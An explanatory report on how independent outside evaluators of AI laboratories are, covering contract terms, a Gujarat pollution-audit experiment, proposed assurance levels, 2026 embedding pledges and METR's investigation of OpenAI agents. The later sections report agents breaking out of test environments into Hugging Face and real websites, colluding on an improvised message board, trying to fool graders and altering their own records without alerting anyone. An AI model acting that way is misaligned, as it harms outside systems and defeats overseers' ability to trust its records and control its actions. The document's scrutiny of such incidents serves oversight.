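Only a laboratory can give outsiders deep access to its internal systems, and it can attach conditions. As a result, it often has the most control over the evaluators with the deepest access.

### Five questions about an evaluator

An evaluator is independent to the extent that the laboratory doesn't control its work. Five questions help to judge this:

1. Who chooses the evaluator? A laboratory that makes the choice can pick a lenient evaluator, or drop a strict one next time.
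2. Who pays? An evaluator that needs repeat business has a reason to please the client.
3. How much access does the evaluator get? This includes time as well as models, documents and staff.
4. Who sets the scope? An honest answer to a narrow question can leave the important one open.
5. Who controls publication? The public may never hear of a finding that the laboratory can block.

The answers for five common arrangements are roughly these:

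| Arrangement | Who chooses | Who pays | Access | Who sets the scope | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test of a publicly sold model | Evaluator | Evaluator or its donors | The same as any customer's | Evaluator | Evaluator |
| Contracted pre-release test | Laboratory | Usually the laboratory | Early versions, sometimes without safeguards | Both, by negotiation | Laboratory, which must approve the text |
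| Government institute | Government | Taxpayers | Whatever the laboratory agrees to | Institute, within that access | Institute, within its agreement with the laboratory |
| Embedded evaluator | Laboratory | Laboratory or evaluator | At most, close to an employee's | Both, by negotiation | Evaluator, after any redactions |
| Legally required auditor | Usually the company | Usually the company | Whatever the law demands | Mostly the law | Mostly the law |

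Buolamwini and Gebru's audit of face-analysis software belongs in the first row. IBM and Microsoft had no say in it, but the researchers could test only what customers could buy. AISI, by contrast, depends on laboratories for access, although they can't hire or dismiss it. It was unable to verify the final safeguards of GPT-5.5.

Evaluators have long complained about short deadlines. In April 2025, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time with simple harnesses, and that more effort would probably have brought out more ability. Apollo Research later had only three days to test Astra.

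Laws that require an audit often leave the company to pick and pay the auditor. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, makes very large online platforms commission a yearly audit at their own expense. But it forbids fees that depend on the result and excludes auditors who have recently sold the platform related services.

### What evaluators sign

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the contracts that evaluators sign before they test unreleased models. Evaluators must get OpenAI's written approval before they publish anything. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the clause doesn't limit the company to those grounds. OpenAI never makes payment depend on the results. It offers to pay all its evaluators, sometimes in free use of its models, but some decline the money.

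The contract defines confidential information broadly, to include its own terms, the outputs of non-public models and whatever the evaluator discovers by using those models. A version counts as non-public if OpenAI hasn't released it by the time the evaluator wants to publish. So if an evaluator finds something alarming in an early version that OpenAI then repairs or abandons, the evaluator needs OpenAI's permission to tell the public. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because raw outputs from a model without safeguards could help an attacker, but the clause also covers findings that are merely embarrassing.

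METR worked under such terms when it reviewed OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model released in August 2025. OpenAI had trained the model to be as dangerous as it could make it, to find out what a malicious user might do with the downloaded weights. METR reviewed the method but didn't repeat the experiments, which need computing power and skills that few organisations outside the laboratories have. OpenAI limited METR's advice to catastrophic risk and to changes it could make within 14 business days. The review didn't cover whether OpenAI should release the weights.

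METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI reported adopting nine, but METR counted eight, probably because it considered one of the nine only partly done. Five of the eight were among those marked urgent.

The review did improve the tests. One recommendation was to double-check ProtocolQA, in which a model looks for mistakes in laboratory instructions. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had beaten the experts' scores on three of four biology tests, but not ProtocolQA, so that test seemed especially important for deciding whether a model had reached OpenAI's "High" danger threshold. An earlier version of ProtocolQA turned out to have overestimated what models could do, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models.

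OpenAI only partly met the urgent recommendation to publish clear criteria for "High". It replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but didn't reveal them. METR's draft report had mentioned differences on this point between an early version of OpenAI's paper and the published one, and OpenAI asked METR to remove that because early drafts were confidential. METR complied, disclosed the edit and said that its conclusions hadn't changed. Readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly what it concerned, but OpenAI's power over publication still limited what the public learned about the weakest part of its response.

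### Testing without permission

Outsiders who test a released model don't need a contract like this, but they must accept the terms of service, which often forbid getting round safeguards. The laboratory can close their accounts and might sue. In the United States, unauthorised access to a computer can also be a crime. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that it wouldn't prosecute good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind private companies, and it's unclear whether it covers someone who tests a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice.

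A legal safe harbour is a promise, by a company or in law, not to take legal action against researchers who follow certain rules, such as reporting a flaw privately before publishing it. Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed one for AI in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They also wanted laboratories to stop suspending good-faith researchers' accounts. Protection from suspension may matter more in practice, because lawsuits are unlikely and a suspension ends a study immediately.

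A safe harbour that is too generous would leave nobody liable for careless testing. This is a realistic worry, because agents in AISI's own cyber tests acted against real people in 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends protecting only testers and auditors who follow established good practice. Even then, a safe harbour wouldn't give anyone access to unreleased models or internal records.

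### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran there with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor, though the rules looked strict in other ways. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit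 of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors presumably weren't taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
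- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Duflo and colleagues call these visits "backchecks".
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system, where the auditors didn't expect it. For particles in boiler smoke, the auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings (73%) were just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

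This table covers all the pollutants and comes from the researchers' estimates, with the last row calculated from the other two:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Readings that back-checks found within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was | 66% | 92% |

The last row is based on the assumption that auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty. On that assumption, a reading above the limit had about a 65% chance of passing under the old system and 14% under the new one. The likelihood ratio of a pass, which measures how far a pass should shift a reader's opinion, rose from about 1.5 to about 7.

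Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants under the new system. So the improvement can't have come only from honest firms replacing dishonest ones.

The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made almost all the cuts. Those plants also faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator issued a closure notice or cut off the power, its harshest steps, in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

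The size of this effect is uncertain. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it, and capping their readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't separate their effects, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Over a longer period, the back-checkers might have started colluding with the auditors. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

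### Which parts carry over to AI

Central payment should be the easiest part to copy. Laboratories could pay into a common fund by a fixed formula, and an outside board could use it to hire evaluators. A second team could also back-check an evaluator by repeating a random sample of its tests on the same model version, as long as the laboratory kept that version and gave the team access.

Random assignment is harder in AI than in Gujarat, where dozens of audit firms measured the same few pollutants. AI has a handful of specialised evaluators, and a group that looks for deception can't simply swap places with one that tests knowledge of biology. Evaluators also need time to learn how a laboratory works. Duflo and colleagues suggest making assignments longer than a year where getting to know a client is expensive.

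Copying the accuracy bonus would be a mistake without a reliable way to measure accuracy. An engineer can return to a chimney and take another reading, but nobody can measure equally well whether a model would deceive its developers. Paying evaluators for each problem they found would encourage them to exaggerate.

There is no evidence that AI evaluators invent results, as many of Gujarat's auditors did. METR and Apollo depend on their reputations. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation is better at keeping auditors honest when a market has few of them, but point out that it has failed in very concentrated American markets. The more likely danger is that a laboratory gives an awkward evaluator less time, or doesn't invite it back.

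The fall in pollution also depended on a regulator that could disconnect a plant's electricity. More truthful reports about AI models might have much less effect if nobody can act on them.

### AI Assurance Levels

Even an independent evaluator can mislead the public by examining too little of a company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", a conclusion that is true of the part examined but not of the company as a whole. An auditor might approve the best-known model while a riskier one runs inside the company with fewer safeguards, or test a set of filters that the company changes a week later.

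Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear how deep an audit goes. The costs and dates are their very uncertain estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can do | What the auditor would still miss | Cost | Feasible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test several versions of one system through an interface; read some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 | Already feasible |
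| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Repeat some of the company's own tests; examine safeguards and decision records; interview staff | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Examine any model, process or decision; monitor continuously | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
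| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspect sites without warning; check the computing hardware itself | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The AAL levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2 the auditor bases its conclusions mainly on evidence it has gathered itself. From AAL-3 up, someone other than the company has to pay the auditor. AAL-4 is modeled on the verification of arms control treaties and is meant to satisfy people who assume the company will cheat if it can.

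Brundage and colleagues want AAL-1 for all frontier AI and, soon, AAL-2 for the most advanced companies. Several of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo, so they have a stake in the proposal. But the levels are useful even to someone who doubts that anyone needs AAL-4.

At the end of 2025, most evaluators had only ordinary customer access, which falls short of AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 and Apollo's three with Astra were AAL-1 at best. METR's later review of Anthropic's pace of development had some features of AAL-2 because it used internal data and staff interviews, but it covered only one subject, and no audit so far comes close to AAL-3.

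### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same on 12 September. Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations had signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They asked that evaluators have full editorial control, receive no payment that depends on their findings, and do no other significant business with the company. They also wanted each laboratory to embed several organisations and let them say where they disagree.

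The voluntary White House Accord followed on 29 September. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes it as encouraging companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", which does not address any of the five questions. A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if they lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings when making decisions.

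Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already ran a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. The joint group breaks the signatories' condition about other business. Accenture has a reputation to protect and far more staff than any nonprofit evaluator, but Arthur Andersen also had a reputation and a large staff when it approved Enron's misleading accounts. Anthropic also discussed pilots that nonprofits would fund themselves, and in October it gave a METR team nearly the same access as an employee.

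On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on the blog thezvi, quotes many of the terms. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims, including that training didn't reward models for working against their developers and that models haven't tried to do so inside the company. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can set its own priorities within that run.

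The publication terms are better than those OpenAI published in 2025. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. A stricter rule covers what employees tell Apollo, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

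This protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also gives the company some control over the information it is least likely to volunteer. Staff may be cautious anyway, because two of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs over their contacts with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI offers access to "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation requires. It presents the agreements as fulfilling the accord and doesn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, because OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for it.

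By late November 2026, both companies had started, but neither had fully met the signatories' conditions. Anthropic had come closer to providing the access it promised, but its paid evaluator was also a business partner. OpenAI had mostly chosen more independent evaluators but had limited what they could examine. Apollo's work at OpenAI lasts as long as an assessment at assurance level AAL-2 and has much of the same access, but it covers only selected models and claims.

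### Voluntary or compulsory checks

A laboratory can withdraw a voluntary pledge whenever the results become inconvenient, and the companies with the most to hide have the least reason to volunteer. Brundage and colleagues add that auditing always takes resources, so careful companies may fall behind careless ones unless all companies take part.

The case for keeping checks voluntary, at least for now, is that nobody yet knows which ones work. Tests written into law in 2026 might be obsolete by 2028, and companies may share less with an auditor they see as part of the government. But a law could guarantee auditors access and independence without prescribing the tests.

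Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI promise to use independent external evaluators for their riskiest models. They can skip external evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

Two California bills introduced in 2025 took different approaches. SB 813 would let the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would get some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection gives companies a strong reason to take part, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier, as the plants in Gujarat did. AB 1405 would require auditors to register with a state agency, which would also collect reports of auditor misconduct, but the bill would do less to make companies hire an auditor.

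*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry organisation that would test advanced models before release. The idea came from an essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Such an organisation could collect fees from all laboratories and assign the evaluators, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Its independence would depend on who appointed its board and whether the government could overrule it.

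### Cost, security, expertise and box-ticking

The cost of an audit is a weak objection for the largest laboratories. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue. But a thorough audit takes months, and delaying a new model could cost far more. Auditors can reduce the delay by examining what changes slowly, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year, and testing only the new model in the weeks before release. For small developers, even AAL-1 could be a burden.

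Funding is a bigger problem for the evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money". An evaluator that refuses the laboratories' money needs funding from donors or a government, which isn't guaranteed.

Security is a serious objection, because every additional person with access to a model's weights or training methods is another possible leak. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Auditors can work on the company's premises and devices, with only a few seeing the most sensitive material, as happens when one company examines another before buying it. Technical solutions are less mature. Anthropic and AISI have tried a system that protects the model from the evaluator and the evaluator's tests from the model's developer, but only on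 small models that weren't in commercial use.

Strict independence rules shrink an already small pool of experts. Many of the people who understand frontier models work for laboratories or used to, and Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period before anyone moves between a laboratory and an auditor. Some of the work doesn't require rare skills, though. An ordinary auditor can check whether a company followed its own release procedure, and a lead auditor can hire specialists for the rest. This is probably the best argument for using a firm like Accenture, provided it has no other business with the laboratory.

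The hardest objection to answer is that audits turn into box-ticking. Gujarat had a detailed standard form, yet its regulator barely read the audits because it assumed they were wrong. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own tests and search for unexpected failures. They also want a nonprofit to hold auditors to government-approved standards, modelled on the private nonprofit that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. These measures would help, but accounting still has scandals. Accountants also describe an "expectations gap", because the public thinks an audit rules out fraud while auditors promise much less. An AI company could exploit the same confusion by advertising an AAL-1 audit as proof of safety, even though the auditor had largely taken the company's word.

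## The 2026 agent incidents: who disclosed what, and when

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that laboratories were testing got into outside computer systems several times. The best-documented case is the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. OpenAI set many of the conditions of their review, so the case is a good test of how much an evaluator can find out under a laboratory's rules.

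### How long the news took

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) had already described incidents at two outside testers, AISI and the security company Irregular. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives the date of OpenAI's first public talk about the agents' behaviour in May.

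| Incident | When it happened | When OpenAI knew | When the public learned | Who disclosed it first | Days until OpenAI knew | Days from then until OpenAI disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in training exchange messages without permission and reach the internet | 12–26 May | About 26 May | 5 August | OpenAI | Up to 14 | About 71 |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the break-in), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Hugging Face | 9 | 1 |
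| GPT-5.6 Sol uses outside accounts and services during AISI's test | 25–28 July | 3 August | 4 August | AISI and OpenAI | 6–9 | 1 |
| An OpenAI model breaks into a real website during Irregular's test | OpenAI gives no date | 29 July | 4 August | OpenAI | Unknown | 6 |

Other cases that year involved the Australian Medicare portal, a German-language website, US government sites, three breaches by Anthropic's models and a test of Google's Gemini with Irregular. Reuters reported the case involving the German-language website.

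Outsiders noticed three of the four incidents in the table before OpenAI did. OpenAI then published within a day in two cases and within six days in the other. AISI noticed the unsanctioned activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but didn't tell OpenAI until 3 August. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in total, two by GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest by another laboratory's models.

In Irregular's test, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the test had an internet connection by mistake. The model broke into the real site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. Irregular also reported related incidents involving other laboratories' models.

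The May activity took much longer to become public, about ten weeks from when an OpenAI team noticed it. No outside company had announced a break-in at that point, so OpenAI was under little pressure to disclose anything.

### Warnings before the break-in

The day on which a company "knew" about a problem depends on how well it follows up its own alarms. A company that ignores an alarm for a month and publishes the day after it finally investigates will seem prompt. By its own account, OpenAI had several warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face:

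- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. The same day, agents in training used other people's accounts on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack.
- On 27 June, an alarm led staff to a run of ExploitGym, the hacking test that later produced the break-in. They saw that the agents had again improvised a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.
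- On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed the internal service that supplied them with software. The next day staff found signs that an intruder had gained administrator control of the service. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it.
- On 7 July, OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. The agents had a new message board by the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the message board at the time. It concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

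Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. Another internal alarm followed on 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored and contacted the company again. Hugging Face replied that its own investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server. By then Hugging Face had also contacted the FBI, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* notes.

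OpenAI therefore probably couldn't have kept its role secret for long, which makes its one-day disclosure weaker evidence of openness than it looks. The list of missed warnings is better evidence, because OpenAI volunteered it even though it makes the company look careless and outsiders would have had trouble discovering most of it.

The chronology is still largely self-reported. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers. METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the company handled the incident.

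### What OpenAI and METR agreed

METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind on 28 July and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms:

- Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the work with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They made three visits of about two days each.
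- OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the records that the investigators saw date from 7 July or later.
- The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six asked which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.
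- METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could always describe the general scope and terms.
- The investigators couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either.

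Of the five questions about an evaluator's independence, only the one about money has a mostly reassuring answer, though the free use of models was worth a lot.

The agreement also excluded several subjects that METR had listed in its proposal. The investigators couldn't examine whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also couldn't assess the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned fixes.

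The end date prevented METR from examining a later incident. OpenAI said it chose 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened that day. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model gained administrator control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says this model belongs to the same family as GPT-6 Astra, though their later training differed. OpenAI began releasing Astra eight days after the reports came out. A customer deciding whether to trust Astra might have cared more about the events of 19 July than about those of the week before.

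### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

A transcript records an agent's actions and chain of thought. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, then received about 200 more. Late on the last day of their first visit, they also received the full contents of the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files.

To estimate how much activity was missing from the transcripts, METR's team drew 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three of those (20%). With so few messages, the true share could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages. It traced a quarter of them and, allowing for matches the search had missed, estimated the share at roughly 30%, which means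 that more than two-thirds of the activity under investigation was missing from the transcripts.

METR had proposed a fuller set of data as an option on 3 August, but OpenAI preferred to go ahead without it because collecting it would take much longer. After the check, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, this time chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the investigators could link 99 to an agent in their collection. Because some transcripts had gaps, they estimate that they had slightly over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

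They learned only on this third visit that agents had altered some of the records. OpenAI and METR had planned a single two-day visit, and a report based on that visit would have missed one of the most important findings.

The transcripts often ran to millions of tokens each, far too long for the three investigators to read. They therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on Sol. Sol wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of them. They caught some serious mistakes. Sol had overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, made up differences between two sets of transcripts, and summarised an agent's plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

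METR saw no sign that Sol had lied, but isn't confident it would have noticed. It also worries that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts it read.

These problems matter less for the totals of messages on the board, which are probably about right because counting takes little judgement. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is much weaker, because it depends on Sol recognising deception. If Sol was too charitable to the agents, the report would understate how deceptive they were. Having another company's model repeat part of the analysis would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

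### How the two reports compare

OpenAI and METR published on the same day, 26 August. METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report, but OpenAI had read several drafts of METR's.

Both describe agents that left their test environment, cooperated without permission and broke into Hugging Face. METR reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board, although OpenAI had meant each one to work alone, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this very rarely stopped them. None alerted a person, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered doing so.

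The reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to steal solutions to the test. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task well before the attack, within hours of finding each other. But they had read the academic paper behind ExploitGym and concluded that a grader would reject answers obtained by cheating. METR says they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked so that they could fool it, though OpenAI wasn't using such a grader.

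METR's evidence includes an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol labelled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It classed the grader as the main motive for around 60% and solutions or transcripts for roughly 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. METR's explanation is probably better, though OpenAI's is more incomplete than false. The difference matters to anyone who relies on test results, because an agent that tries to fool its grader casts doubt on every score the grader produces, including reassuring ones.

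METR and OpenAI conflict more sharply over the altered records. METR found clear evidence of false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the cases it found were small, obvious trials, and it saw no agent succeed in rewriting its earlier history. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use a different set of logs from the one it gave METR, or if OpenAI counted only attempts that would have misled a monitor. Neither report explains the difference. OpenAI could have addressed it, since METR's draft of 19 August already covered what the team had learned on the third visit.

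OpenAI's report also contains findings that METR couldn't have produced. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests. Some of those 198 may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to join the board. Both patterns support the explanation that agents turned to cheating when they couldn't solve a task honestly.

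OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training. In some training tasks, agents received a reward after going outside the task's limits, which taught them to do it again. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that led to the internal research model. This explanation is plausible and doesn't flatter OpenAI, but outsiders have seen only the company's summary of the data.

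The claims about safeguards need more caution. OpenAI reports that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the agents' activity, and that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. METR's agreement did not cover safeguards, though the investigators thought it likely that OpenAI's filters would have blocked many of the agents' actions. OpenAI revised its monitoring after the incident, so we would expect the new version to detect that break-in. This is little evidence of how well it would detect a different one.

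Reassuringly, neither report found much evidence that agents had tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated graders and security systems. But their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent findings would be, because OpenAI supplied the data for both reports and METR used an OpenAI model to search it.

OpenAI had no such control over the account Hugging Face published on 29 July. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Hugging Face said it cut off the attackers on 13 July, which matches what METR found in the transcripts. This agreement is more convincing because the records came from different companies, but Hugging Face could describe only what happened on its own systems.

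Forlini points out that OpenAI left out the instructions it had given the agents. According to METR's summary, the instructions told the agents to use one specified weakness in each target and warned that any other approach would count as a failure. METR doesn't print the full text, so readers can't judge whether the wording encouraged the agents to look for a way round the restriction.

METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. It suspects that something external shut them down before they could submit their answers. If so, nobody knows whether their cheating would have worked. Without access to the internal model, outsiders can't repeat the incident under slightly different conditions to find out what caused it.

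### Whether the investigation was independent

In a footnote, the investigators acknowledge that they worried about deterring AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this concern "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". They stand by their substantive claims.

Some critics deny that the report was independent, because OpenAI, the company under investigation, could remove text and decides whether METR gets access and free use of its models next time. They think OpenAI gained the good publicity of an outside investigation without accepting real scrutiny. Others objected that the team was too small and the questions too narrow, or that using Sol would fail completely if AI models were covering for each other. One argued that METR should have publicly withdrawn once it was clear that the agents had begun to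 cooperate before the period for which METR had full records.

METR defends itself mostly by being open about the terms. It states at the top of the report that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. The private version quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published one. METR paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. It also credits OpenAI with answering questions freely and providing more data when the first sets proved incomplete, and calls the exercise an excellent precedent.

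The critics are right that this falls well short of independence in other fields, such as air crash investigation, where the airline doesn't choose which week investigators may examine. The findings are still useful. OpenAI would hardly have chosen to tell the public that agents had falsified some of its records or that 700 of them had joined an attack, yet both findings survived its review. Its power to redact evidently didn't limit the report to favourable findings.

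It's harder to know what the report would have contained under other terms. METR's statement about redactions covers only deleted information, not changes of emphasis and tone, some of which the investigators made after feedback from OpenAI, or answers to questions they weren't allowed to ask. The report is therefore better evidence of the problems it describes than of the absence of others.

### METR's call for root-cause investigations

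METR wants AI companies to systematically record incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them thoroughly. The Decoder notes that METR had already documented 44 incidents in May 2026, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by fabricating results or hiding what they had done.

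An investigation on METR's model would establish what the agents did and why, then look for the cause in their training and judge whether the developer's fix would address it. The access that this requires is well beyond what METR got at OpenAI:

| What METR's proposal asks for | What METR got for the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
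| Complete transcripts, or the means to recreate the incident | Transcripts covering a bit over 90% of activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Out of scope |
| Ideally, experiments that retrain a model without some of its data | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

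The case for finding root causes is strong. OpenAI can block the route its agents took out of their test environment, but if training rewards agents for going outside their limits, later agents will probably look for another way out. An outsider with access to the training data could tell whether the company has fixed the underlying problem.

The drawbacks are cost and, as with other deep audits, the risk of leaks. Retraining a frontier model without part of its data could be extremely expensive, although experiments on smaller models might help answer some of the same questions. METR accepts that a full investigation would be slow and suggests doing narrower ones early to give the public the basic facts, roughly as it did at OpenAI.

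A company could still decline such an investigation, and some of the critics would prefer a law requiring one after serious incidents. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Investigators with legal powers wouldn't have to worry about being invited back.

Even then, someone has to report the incident. A plane crash is hard to hide, but in May and June 2026 only people working at OpenAI could have reported the message boards. Outside investigators also need company staff to feel free to talk to them, and in October OpenAI dismissed METR's contact there, for disputed reasons.

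## What employees can reveal that outside tests cannot

An outside evaluator tests the model that a laboratory hands over. Employees also see how the laboratory built, tested and released it, including things that leave no trace in the finished model:

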